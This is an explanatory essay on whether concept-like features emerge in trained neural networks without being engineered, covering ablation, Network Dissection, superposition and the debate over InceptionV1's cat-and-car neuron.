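# Is Interpretability Inherent in Deep Learning, or Must It Be Engineered?

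## What the question asks

A deep neural network is a mathematical function made of many layers of simple units, with thousands to many billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers choose the function's general shape, and an automatic procedure tunes the weights on examples until the outputs are good. The finished network may sort photographs or continue a piece of text very well, but the people who built it cannot tell how it does so by reading the weights. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain how trained networks produce their outputs.

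*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, traces the discovery of recognisable features inside networks back to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that a network's internal units can come to encode interpretable features. In 2015 and 2016, researchers examined the neurons of networks trained on text, one at a time and by hand, and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets, line length or negation. Because nobody had labelled features such as brackets for those networks, findings like these suggest that interpretability might be inherent in deep learning, a by-product of ordinary training. The alternative is that ordinary training produces only a little readable structure, and that anyone who wants a readable network has to engineer one.

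### Training, neurons and directions

Training begins with random weights and a loss, a single number that measures how bad the outputs are. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its loss is the average surprise at each next token:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers L. An image classifier trains in the same way, with the correct label in place of the next token. Engineers often add a term that discourages large weights. But the formula has no term for intelligibility, so two networks that make identical predictions get the same L even if one is much harder to understand.

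A neuron is one unit of the network. It takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies a nonlinear function, often one that turns negative values into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. A layer is a set of neurons that operate in parallel, so for each input the layer produces a list of activations. These are the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons, such as 0.6 times one plus 0.8 times another. A network can represent a property on a single neuron or along a direction that combines hundreds of them.

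Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running sum of vectors called the residual stream. Each layer contains an MLP block, which processes each token position separately through a wide layer of hidden units. When researchers refer to a neuron in a language model, they usually mean one of these units.

### Ablation and faithfulness

Suppose a photo classifier has a hidden layer of three neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 each have activation 1 when the photo contains a wing and 0 otherwise. Neuron 3 does the same for a beak. The classifier multiplies the activations by 3, 3 and 0, adds the results, and labels the photo "bird" if the total exceeds 2. A photo of a robin scores 6.

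A probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen property from a network's activations, would detect "beak" perfectly from this layer, even though the classifier doesn't use beaks at all. An experimenter can show this by ablation, which means switching off part of the network, or fixing it at its average value, and checking how the output changes. The robin still scores 6 with neuron 3 off, but it scores 0 and loses its label when both wing neurons are off.

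Suppose the classifier labels a photo "bird" when it detects a wing, but someone describes it as detecting a beak. If every bird photo in the test set shows both and no other photo shows either, the wing and beak descriptions predict the same labels. Only the wing description is faithful, meaning that it matches what the network computes, and showing this requires an intervention. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where explanation and model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps also match. On these photos, the beak description has only behavioural faithfulness.

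Ablation can also mislead. With only neuron 1 off, the robin scores 3 and keeps its label, so an experimenter who watched only the labels would conclude that neuron 1 does nothing. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, warns that redundant pathways can make a feature the network uses look dispensable. Barez and colleagues define the necessity of a part as one minus the ratio of performance after ablation to performance before. Neuron 1's necessity is 0.5 if performance means the score, and 0 if it means labeling the robin correctly. To test sufficiency, the experimenter ablates everything else instead. With only neuron 1 left, the robin keeps its label and half its score. The result also depends on the value that replaces a neuron's activation. If half the photos contain wings, each wing neuron's average activation is 0.5, and fixing both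 at that average leaves the robin with a score of 3 and its label intact.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's three tests for whether activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and it must be possible to make the network misrepresent the property. Neuron 3 passes the first test but fails the second. The wing neurons pass all three. Copying their activations from the robin into a run on a photo of a teapot makes the classifier label the teapot a bird.

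### Three claims under one word

Someone who calls neural networks interpretable may be claiming that concept-like structure exists in them, that some method can find it, or that a person can understand enough of it for a given purpose. Each of these claims can be true without the next. A layer of a thousand neurons has infinitely many directions, so a network could represent "plural subject" along one that nobody has thought to examine. And a method could return a million accurate features while nobody could use them to predict what the network will do next.

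The claim about understanding is the hardest to pin down because it depends on who is trying to understand. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) calls a function interpretable to a user if the user, given the inputs translated into familiar terms, reasons to the same result as the function. On this definition, any function is interpretable in principle to someone, and interpretability comes in degrees. Checking every possible input is infeasible, since even a picture of a hundred black-or-white pixels has about 10³⁰ possible versions. Barez and colleagues recommend a more practical measure, which compares how often people correctly predict a model's behaviour with and without an explanation. How much understanding is enough depends on the purpose, and crudely steering a model requires much less than giving a guarantee about its behaviour.

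In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2018) distinguishes several ideas that the word "interpretability" covers: simulatability (a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time), decomposability (each part has an intuitive explanation), algorithmic transparency (one can prove things about the training procedure, such as that it reaches a unique solution) and post hoc explanation, which may be useful without describing the mechanism. Anyone who calls a model interpretable therefore has to say which they mean. Emergent concepts would mainly help with decomposability, and would not make a network with billions of weights simulatable. Lipton points out that a linear model with a huge number of inputs is not simulatable either, so the common contrast between interpretable linear models and opaque deep ones is too simple.

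### The argument for emergence

Why would training that ignores intelligibility produce concepts? Different authors defend different parts of the answer. Put together, it runs:

1. Tasks reward a network for tracking whatever generates the data, because those regularities carry over to new examples.
2. A network has limited capacity, which favours parts that serve many purposes over a separate part for every case.
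3. The architecture favours some axes over others, so reusable parts tend to settle where an observer can look for them, for instance on single neurons.
4. People's concepts track the same regularities.

If all four hold, ordinary training should yield internal parts that correspond to human concepts although nobody labelled those concepts.

Shortcuts threaten the claim about tasks. Lipton imagines a set of images in which the only orange things are basketballs. A classifier that learned "orange" would identify basketballs very well, even on held-out images from the same set. Broader training should help, because each additional example and task is a further constraint and fewer internal representations satisfy them all, as Huh and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. An experimenter who knows what generates the data can test for a shortcut by constructing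 inputs on which the generator and the shortcut would give different answers. The claim would be supported if the network's internal variable followed the generator.

Limited capacity may lead a network to reuse concepts. The philosopher Tim Räz, in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (2023), describes concepts as competing for a finite amount of space, so a network that must recognise both cats and dogs can use "fur" and "paw" for both. Evidence for this would include single parts whose ablation damages several outputs at once, and an amount of sharing that changes with the size of the network. The same pressure may well make single neurons hard to read, since a crowded network can store more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions (superposition). The "capacity hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues points the other way, because a bigger network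 can express more functions and so is more likely to include the best representation. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) adds a third idea, that gradient descent tends towards structurally simple solutions anyway, which would favour reuse even where space is plentiful.

A specific mechanism supports the premise about axes. Inside an MLP block, the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes a privileged basis, meaning a set of axes singled out by the architecture. No operation does this in the residual stream, and Barez and colleagues note that features there may lie along arbitrary directions. But an axis can matter to the computation without representing a single clear concept. Establishing the premise therefore requires showing that neurons match concepts better than random directions in the same layer do, and better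 than neurons in an untrained network do.

The premise that people track the same regularities has the least direct support. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe a strong version, "natural abstractions", on which the world favours certain concepts and any cognitive system would gravitate towards them. Similarity between independently trained networks, often offered as evidence, supports this premise only weakly, because two networks can agree on something that no person would recognise. *Representation biases* (2025) also raises the possibility that networks converge mainly on the easiest features, whether or not those matter most to the computation. Better evidence would come from features extracted without human labels, if people working separately described them in the same way and accurately enough to predict when they will be active on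 new inputs.

Even if every premise is true, it follows only that the concepts exist. They may still be hard to find, and people may not be able to combine them into an understanding of the whole network.

### Three ways it could fail

The interpretable structure might account for only part of what a network does. A network could have a few hundred readable neurons and still do most of its computation in other ways. One way to test this is to replace a layer's activations with a reconstruction from the identified parts and measure how much performance recovers. If the loss is 3.0 for the intact network, 5.0 with the layer ablated and 3.2 with the reconstruction, the identified parts recover 90% of the performance lost to ablation. The other 10% may be noise, or it may depend on the structure of most interest.

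It might also be unfaithful to the computation, like the beak neuron. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which compared 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems, found that the models' shared representations encode task-relevant information that the models do not use. The natural way to check for this is to intervene on the model, but interventions can also mislead. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* describes a case where researchers changed a model's answer by editing activations along a direction, but the edit worked through a pathway that had previously been inactive. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the related point that changing the output by intervening on a component shows that the component can control a behaviour, though other components might control it equally well.

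The structure might also be visible only through a particular probe. A method that matches neurons against a fixed list of labelled concepts can return only items from that list, and even the best match may be wrong. Räz suggests that a network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars where a person sees an aeroplane. Methods without a list also rely on assumptions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a few active entries from a large learned dictionary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that this presupposes that features are sparse and lie along directions. The check here is to run the same analysis on a network that has learned nothing, which serves as a random baseline.

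### Optimists and sceptics

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the hopeful position the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form holds that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence of a suitable kind, and its weak form holds that they can understand most of it. They do not define which kinds are suitable. The threat to both forms is what they call alien concepts, features that a network depends on but that no explanation could make comprehensible to people. They offer the principle as a conjecture and give no arguments that it is true, but they do argue that interpretability research needs at least the weak form, since otherwise it will run into limits that no better method can remove.

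*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023), a critique addressed to researchers in explainable AI, states the sceptical position most bluntly. It lists "Current Deep Nets Accidentally Learn Human Concepts" among the field's misconceptions. One reason it gives is dropout, a training technique that switches off neurons at random and so discourages reliance on any single one. This counts against concepts being represented by individual neurons, but a concept represented by a direction spread over many neurons could survive dropout. The paper also cites experiments in which removing the supposed "wing" neuron of a bird classifier changed its performance little or not at all. This result is serious if the network was not using wings, but much less so if another neuron served the same function, as in the toy classifier above. Distinguishing these cases requires ablating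 the candidate neurons together.

Their remaining reasons concern what training requires. People share concepts partly because they must communicate, which a network doesn't need to do in training. People also face many tasks, while a simple classifier has only one and can rely on shortcuts. Both points seem right for image classifiers. They are weaker for language models, which train on a very wide range of text that people wrote to communicate.

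The two positions disagree less than they first appear to. Explanatory optimism requires only that people could learn a network's concepts, given time, tools and good explanations. A network might meet that requirement even if people recognised none of its concepts at first sight. Freiesleben and König doubt even that people could learn these concepts, but their arguments mostly address the stronger claim that networks already use human ones.

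Some researchers build interpretability into training so that they don't have to depend on the answer. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that standard training never ties human-readable labels to the computation that makes the predictions, so they add that tie during training. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey and colleagues, 2025) listed as still unsolved the question of whether networks can be trained to be interpretable by default with little loss in performance.

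## Object detectors inside image classifiers

The classic evidence for emergent concepts dates from 2014 to 2020 and comes from image classifiers that are now obsolete. Images are convenient for testing because anyone can check whether a picture contains what a neuron supposedly detects. Most of these classifiers were convolutional networks, in which a neuron is a filter that the network applies at every position in the image. Its activation is therefore a grid of numbers, called an activation map, with high values where the image matches the filter's pattern.

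Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, trained a convolutional network on 2.4 million photographs, each labelled only with one of 205 types of scene, such as bedroom or art gallery. The network picked the right type for half of the test photographs. To see what it relied on, they deleted objects one at a time from photographs in which people had already outlined them. Each time, they deleted the object whose removal least lowered the network's score for the correct scene, and they stopped when the network got the scene wrong. The bed remained at the end in 87% of bedrooms, compared with 28% for walls and 21% for windows.

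Then, for each neuron, they collected the images that activated it most strongly and covered small patches of each image in turn, at about 5,000 positions, to find which part the neuron responded to. Crowdworkers looked at the top 60 images for each neuron with that part marked, typed whatever common theme they saw, and flagged images that didn't fit. In each layer, about 60% of neurons had a theme that fitted more than three-quarters of their images. Early layers responded mostly to colours and simple shapes, while later layers responded more often to objects and scenes.

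The last convolutional stage had 256 neurons, and 141 of them detected objects, although the training labels did not name any objects. Fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people, and six to lamps, each to a different kind. Zhou and colleagues could not tell whether the other 115 had learned incompletely or represented scenes through textures and parts. A network of the same design trained on ImageNet, a collection of images with object labels, had fewer object detectors.

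Which objects the network learned to detect depended on the task. The number of neurons that detected an object correlated only moderately (0.54) with how often the object appeared in photographs, but strongly (0.84) with the number of scene types for which it was the best single clue. This supports the premise that training rewards a network for tracking regularities that are useful for its task. However, the network may never develop a detector for an object that doesn't help it tell scenes apart.

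### Scoring a neuron against labelled regions

Crowdworkers are slow, and they saw only each neuron's 60 strongest images. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced them with a calculation. They merged several datasets into one, called Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts that range from colours and textures to object parts and whole scenes. Most of the labels mark exactly which pixels belong to the concept. For each neuron, the method runs as follows:

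1. Run every image in Broden through the network and record the neuron's activation map.
2. Find the threshold that the neuron's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark every pixel above the threshold. The marked pixels form the neuron's mask.
4. For each concept, compute the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both the mask and the concept's regions, divided by the number in either.
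5. Label the neuron with the concept that has the highest IoU, provided that it exceeds 0.04.

A layer's score is the number of different concepts that its neurons match.

Suppose the dataset contains a million pixels, so a neuron's mask covers 5,000 of them. Lamps cover 8,000 pixels, and 1,000 pixels lie in both. The union is 5,000 + 8,000 − 1,000 = 12,000 pixels, and the IoU is 1,000 / 12,000, or about 0.083. Unless another concept scores higher, the neuron counts as a lamp detector, even though four-fifths of its mask lies on other things. The cutoff is lenient but well above chance, since a mask of the same size placed at random would overlap the lamps by about 40 pixels, for an IoU of about 0.003.

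A low IoU can also understate how useful a detector is. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) applied a similar procedure to VGG-16, a larger classifier trained on 365 types of scene. One neuron matched airplanes with an IoU of only 0.09. Yet its peak activation separated ImageNet's airplanes from its other objects with 85.6% accuracy on a balanced test, where guessing gives 50%. The training labels included "airfield" and "hangar" but not "airplane".

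The method's labels are less reliable than the ones people write. On neurons in the last convolutional layer that people found interpretable, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. This is partly because the method can only choose from a fixed list of concepts. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) also points out that the neurons that match a listed concept are not always the ones people can interpret. One way to check a label is to edit the image. *LINE* (2026), which uses a language model to propose labels, used an image generator to erase only the named object from photographs and measured the effect on the neuron's activation.

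### Rotating the axes

Researchers reported in 2013 that random combinations of neurons looked as meaningful as single neurons. If they were right, concepts may lie along most directions in a layer. A neuron is just one of those directions, so there would be little reason to study neurons in particular.

Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the axes of a layer. Suppose a layer has two neurons, one that responds to lamps with activation a and one that responds to beds with activation b. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees replaces these activations with 0.71(a + b) and 0.71(b − a), so each new axis responds to both objects. No information is lost, because the next layer can recover a by subtracting the second number from the first and multiplying by 0.71.

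They applied a random rotation Q to the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, a classifier design they had trained on scenes. Let f(x) be the layer's output for image x and g the rest of the network. Since Qᵀ reverses the rotation, g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x)), and the predictions are identical. Yet the rotated axes matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original neurons. Partial rotations removed fewer detectors than full ones. A longer account, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), also describes retraining the later layers from scratch on the rotated activations. Accuracy reached 51.7%, compared with 51.9% after retraining without the rotation.

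So training had aligned many of the concepts with individual neurons, although the network would have classified scenes just as well if they had been spread across other axes.

The likely reason is the privileged basis described earlier. Without a nonlinearity, a two-layer network computes W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are its weight matrices. As *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) explains, this equals W₂O⁻¹OW₁x for any rotation O, so rotating the axes doesn't change the output or the training loss. A nonlinearity that acts on each neuron separately makes the choice of axes matter. For example, a nonlinearity that sets negative values to zero turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (0, −1.41), which the nonlinearity turns into (0, 0), erasing the information. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes a privileged basis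 as an incentive for features to line up with neurons, but stresses that it doesn't guarantee they will.

*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested the explanation by changing the axes along which the nonlinearity acts. In one small digit classifier with a layer of 24 neurons, the activations after training lined up with the new axes and no longer with the neurons. This suggests that readable neurons are partly a side effect of a design choice that engineers make for other reasons. A follow-up, *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025), cautions that the experiment showed a tendency but did not establish that the nonlinearity alone is enough to cause it.

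Other choices in training can weaken the alignment. Batch normalization, a standard technique that rescales activations during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but considerably reduced the number of concepts its neurons matched. Bau and colleagues suspect that rescaling makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes as it learns. (Some later methods, such as concept whitening, build the alignment in on purpose.)

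Dropout, which Freiesleben and König cite as a reason to doubt that single neurons represent concepts, has mixed effects on how interpretable neurons are. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) found in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that applying it to the last convolutional layer greatly reduced the number of interpretable neurons in that layer. But AlexNet normally uses dropout only after its convolutional layers, and when Bau and colleagues removed it, the last convolutional layer gained texture detectors and lost object detectors.

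Layer width also affects how many concept detectors form. Tripling the last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 neurons produced many more at almost the same accuracy, though widening it further added few. This fits the idea that neurons are harder to interpret when concepts have to share them, as with the neuron in InceptionV1, another image classifier, that responds to both cats and cars.

### Whether the network uses its detectors

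A neuron can match a concept and still contribute nothing, like the beak neuron in the toy bird classifier. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether selective neurons matter more than others. They measured each neuron's class selectivity:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. A neuron that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1.

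Morcos and colleagues then set neurons to zero one at a time and measured how much the test loss rose. In a digit classifier, a neuron's selectivity hardly correlated with the rise in loss (0.095). In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing selective neurons tended to raise the loss less. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. They suggested that highly selective neurons may even hurt performance, and that studying them may mislead researchers about how networks work.

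Zhou and colleagues replied in 2018 that removing a neuron can sharply reduce accuracy on some classes while barely changing the average. When they removed a neuron that responded to beds from a scene classifier, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. With 365 classes, a loss of 23 points in one of them lowers the average by about 0.06 points. For more than half of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, removing the neuron lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Searching 365 classes for the worst damage will turn up some by chance, so they also removed random directions from a rotated version of the layer. Removing these directions did damage that was less concentrated on particular classes.

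In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues removed neurons in groups, in case other neurons could make up for the loss of a single one. They tested how well VGG-16 could tell one scene type from all others on balanced tests, and ranked the 512 neurons in its last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced accuracy. They used separate images for the ranking and the final test. For ski resorts, the four most important neurons detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

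| Neurons removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" (chance 50%) | Accuracy on all 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The result for ski resorts was typical. Averaged over all classes, removing the 20 most important neurons reduced accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points. These results weaken Freiesleben and König's argument from the "wing" neuron, which relied on removing a single neuron.

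Bau and colleagues chose the 20 neurons for the damage their removal did, so this experiment establishes that the classifier relies on a few neurons for each class, but not that it relies on them because they detect concepts. A second experiment in the same study comes closer to showing that. It used an image generator trained without labels to produce pictures of churches, and the researchers chose its neurons by concept. Setting the 20 neurons that best matched trees to zero removed 53.3% of the tree pixels from the generated pictures. The buildings stayed, and the generator filled in walls and windows where trees had stood.

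### Training against selectivity

Ablation can reveal what a finished network relies on, but not whether the network had to develop that way. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, addressed this by changing the training itself. They added the average class selectivity of all neurons to the loss:

loss = classification loss − α × (mean selectivity)

A negative α penalises selective neurons and a positive α rewards them. In a network trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, setting α to −1 lowered mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training. Only stronger penalties reduced accuracy. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest setting, and at α = 5 accuracy fell to about 25%.

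To check whether the penalty had only moved selectivity from individual neurons to combinations of neurons, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the most selective combinations. The maximum selectivity fell too, except in the final two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. Object detectors are most common in those layers, so some of the structure there may have shifted to combinations of neurons rather than disappearing.

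Their experiments also measure selectivity for classes, but a concept detector need not be selective for a class. A perfect tree detector that responds equally to half of all scene types would score only about 0.33 for class selectivity. Penalising class selectivity could leave such a detector mostly intact, or even favour it over one that responds to a single scene. Morcos and colleagues made a similar point in 2018, noting that they had not tested selectivity for features.

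Even so, the results count against the strongest version of the claim that interpretability is inherent. Ordinary training does produce selective neurons, and the ablations indicate that trained networks use them, but equally accurate networks can have much less selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) left open why networks learn selectivity if they can perform well without it. The privileged basis may be part of the answer, since it biases training toward the neuron axes even when other arrangements would work as well.

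### Concept detectors in vision transformers

A convolutional network can combine only nearby parts of an image in its early layers, which makes a progression from simple patterns to whole objects almost unavoidable. Many newer vision models are transformers, which can combine information from the entire image in their first layer, so their design does not force this progression.

In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) still found this order in four vision transformers trained in different ways. They labelled the 768 outputs of the MLP block in each of 12 layers with CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model trained on images and captions to choose the best of 20,000 common words for each output. Colours dominated the first layer but had almost vanished by the last, where objects, animals and plants dominated instead. The early layers had under 100 different concepts,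 and that number roughly doubled in later layers, partly because early outputs duplicate one another. In one model's first layer, 19 outputs had the label "green".

These counts do not measure how much of a transformer is readable. Dorszewski and colleagues kept only labels that scored above the layer's average, which leaves about 40% of the outputs in every layer regardless of quality. The outputs also feed directly into the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, so a comparison with rotated axes would be more important here than it was for AlexNet.

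Labels in training seem to matter less than they once did. In 2017, Bau and colleagues found that networks trained without human labels had many texture detectors but few object detectors. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) tested whether single coordinates could pick out 12 broad categories, such as cats or furniture, in DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels. A coordinate passed if it ranked a random image from the category above a random image from outside it more than 70% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. This is a much looser standard than outlining an object. DINOv2 had a passing coordinate for nine categories, but not for dogs, and a transformer of the same design trained with labels had one for 11.

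It is less clear whether transformers use the patterns that look most like concepts. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) identified the activation pattern that correlated most closely with each class. In the deeper half of a vision transformer, removing that pattern hurt other classes more than the class it matched. This may be because the information driving the decision has by then moved into the residual stream, and the late MLP blocks represent the class clearly but contribute little to recognizing it.

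## A neuron that answers to cats and cars

If training gave each neuron one concept, people could understand a network by studying its neurons one at a time. InceptionV1, a 2014 convolutional network trained to classify ImageNet images, became the standard example of why this might fail. Google Research's *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes how the network passes an image through about ten layers, each with hundreds of neurons, and then picks one of 1,000 labels, such as "snorkel" or "frying pan".

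Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons by hand and concluded in *Zoom In* that most are understandable, including some that had puzzled them at first. One puzzling family turned out to detect where fine detail meets a smooth pattern, which helps the network find the edge of an object against a blurred background. But other neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, and the researchers called these polysemantic. Their example, neuron 55 in layer 4e (4e:55), responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

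A neuron can respond to varied images without being polysemantic. Another InceptionV1 neuron responds to dog heads facing either left or right. Earlier layers detect the two orientations separately and the neuron combines them, so "dog head" still describes it. Olah and colleagues argued that the cats and cars that activate 4e:55 have no such feature in common. They used feature visualisation, which repeatedly adjusts an image's pixels to increase a chosen neuron's activation. This produced a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, and they concluded that the neuron was detecting these things and "not some subtle shared feature". The example spread widely, and AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons*, an introduction for newcomers, uses it to illustrate the term.

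Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to read because one connection between them can stand for many. Olah and colleagues point out that a connection between two neurons with five meanings each amounts to 25 connections.

They also described a circuit that seemed to explain why such neurons form. In layer 4c, one neuron detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom of its input region and car windows at the top. The next layer seemed to have no equally pure car detector. Instead, the car neuron fed into several neurons that mainly detected dogs. InceptionV1 has many dog neurons because it must distinguish more than a hundred breeds. Olah and colleagues proposed that the network was spreading its car feature over the dog neurons to free neurons for more important tasks, and they called this superposition. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, a later layer can still distinguish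 them.

Suppose that four neurons each detect a different kind of dog, and that any dog activates one of them at 1. A car activates all four at 0.5. A later neuron that adds the four activations gets 1 for a dog and 2 for a car, so it can detect cars by responding only to totals above 1.5. The four neurons together represent "car", though none of them does so alone. The scheme fails when two dogs of different kinds appear in one photograph, because their activations also add up to 2.

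### Two features in one dimension

*Toy Models of Superposition* turned this idea into a small network that anyone can analyse completely. The network receives a list x of features, compresses it into a shorter list of hidden numbers, Wx, and then tries to rebuild the original:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction the network assigns to one feature. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂.

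In the smallest case, two features share one hidden number. Each feature is present (1) with probability p and absent (0) otherwise, independently of the other. The first feature has a weight of +1, the second has a weight of −1, and b is zero.

| Features present | Hidden number | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| First only | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second only | −1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
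| Both | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 |

The network makes a mistake only when both features are present, which happens with probability p², so the expected error is 2p². Alternatively, the network can use the hidden number only for the first feature and always guess the second at its mean, p. That guess is off by 1 − p with probability p and by p with probability 1 − p, so the expected squared error is p(1 − p).

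If each feature is present with probability p = 0.1, sharing gives a loss of 0.02 and dropping a feature gives a loss of 0.09. Sharing is better whenever 2p² < p(1 − p), which simplifies to p < 1/3. At p = 0.01, the loss from sharing is about fifty times smaller. At p = 0.5, dropping a feature is better, with a loss of 0.25 compared with 0.5 for sharing.

The ReLU is essential here. Without it, the first feature alone would produce the output (1, −1), and the expected error would rise to 2p, which is always worse than dropping a feature. This is why *Toy Models of Superposition* says that superposition allows more compression than a linear model could achieve, but it causes "interference" that a nonlinearity has to filter out.

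The same thing happens with more features. *Toy Models of Superposition* gave the network five features and two hidden numbers. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three, but it stored additional ones if they were rare. All five fit in two dimensions if their directions are spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. With suitable weights and constants, the network can then rebuild any feature exactly when it appears alone. But if two features that are not neighbours appear together, the output misses both and contains a weak trace of the absent feature between them.

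So superposition can be the best solution when features are rare and space is limited. This doesn't establish that image classifiers use it, because they differ from the toy network in at least two ways. First, the features in the two-feature example are independent, so the network cannot save space by merging related ones, as a classifier could by treating vans and sports cars as "car". Second, the toy network's hidden numbers can be negative, while the activations of InceptionV1's neurons cannot. If cats pushed a neuron to +1 and cars pushed it to −1, its ReLU would change the −1 to 0. A neuron that stored both would have to respond positively to both, and the next layer would need other neurons to tell them apart. Evidence for superposition in InceptionV1 should therefore include later neurons that distinguish cats from cars.

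### The V shape

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata withdrew both readings he had helped publish in 2020. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and argues in it that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1.

Cammarata now holds that 4e:55 detects a V shape. According to 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a report from the Chinese technology site Leiphone, the neuron also responds to the pointed faces of foxes, jets of flame and the V-shaped sprays of a fireboat. Round things, such as balls and wheels, suppress it. Cammarata's team reached this reading by changing the visualisation method. They constrained the artificial images to activate the network as real photographs do, and they looked at what suppresses the neuron as well as what excites it. On their account, the older method added whiskers and fur because ImageNet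 contains so many cats and dogs that the optimiser drifts towards them.

This is plausible. Olah and colleagues had already found neurons that looked mysterious until someone thought of the right description, and a fixed list of object names would not have included "V shape". But their argument for feature visualisation was causal. They argued that everything in the final image is there because it raised the neuron's activation. If so, whiskers may raise it too, even if real photographs would seldom lead the optimiser to add them. The V-shape explanation also has to account for the cat legs.

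The 2020 work set a demanding standard for claims like this. To show that certain neurons in layer 3b detect curves, Olah and colleagues drew artificial curves at many angles, and rotated photographs until one neuron stopped responding and the neuron for the next angle started. They read the detection rule from the incoming weights and checked that later neurons used the curves to detect circles and spirals. They also replaced the learned weights with handwritten ones and got similar behaviour. For 4e:55, the most informative test might be simpler. An experimenter could draw a plain V on an empty background, then edit a photograph of a cat so that its face is round but its whiskers remain. The new reading would be much better supported if the activation depended on the outline. If it depended on the whiskers, the old reading would still be at least partly right.

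### Whether anything reads the car code

The dog neurons matter more to the theory because superposition got its name from them. Cammarata writes that no later neuron reads the combination that supposedly stood for "car". In the example with four dog neurons, this would mean nothing in the next layer adds up the four activations and checks whether the total exceeds 1.5, so the network could not use the combination.

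His team, 高 reports, traced gradients and ablated parts of the circuit, and now thinks the supposed dog neurons respond to anything symmetrical that faces the camera, whether a dog or a car. The car signal then continues into later circuits, some of which classify cars and others dogs.

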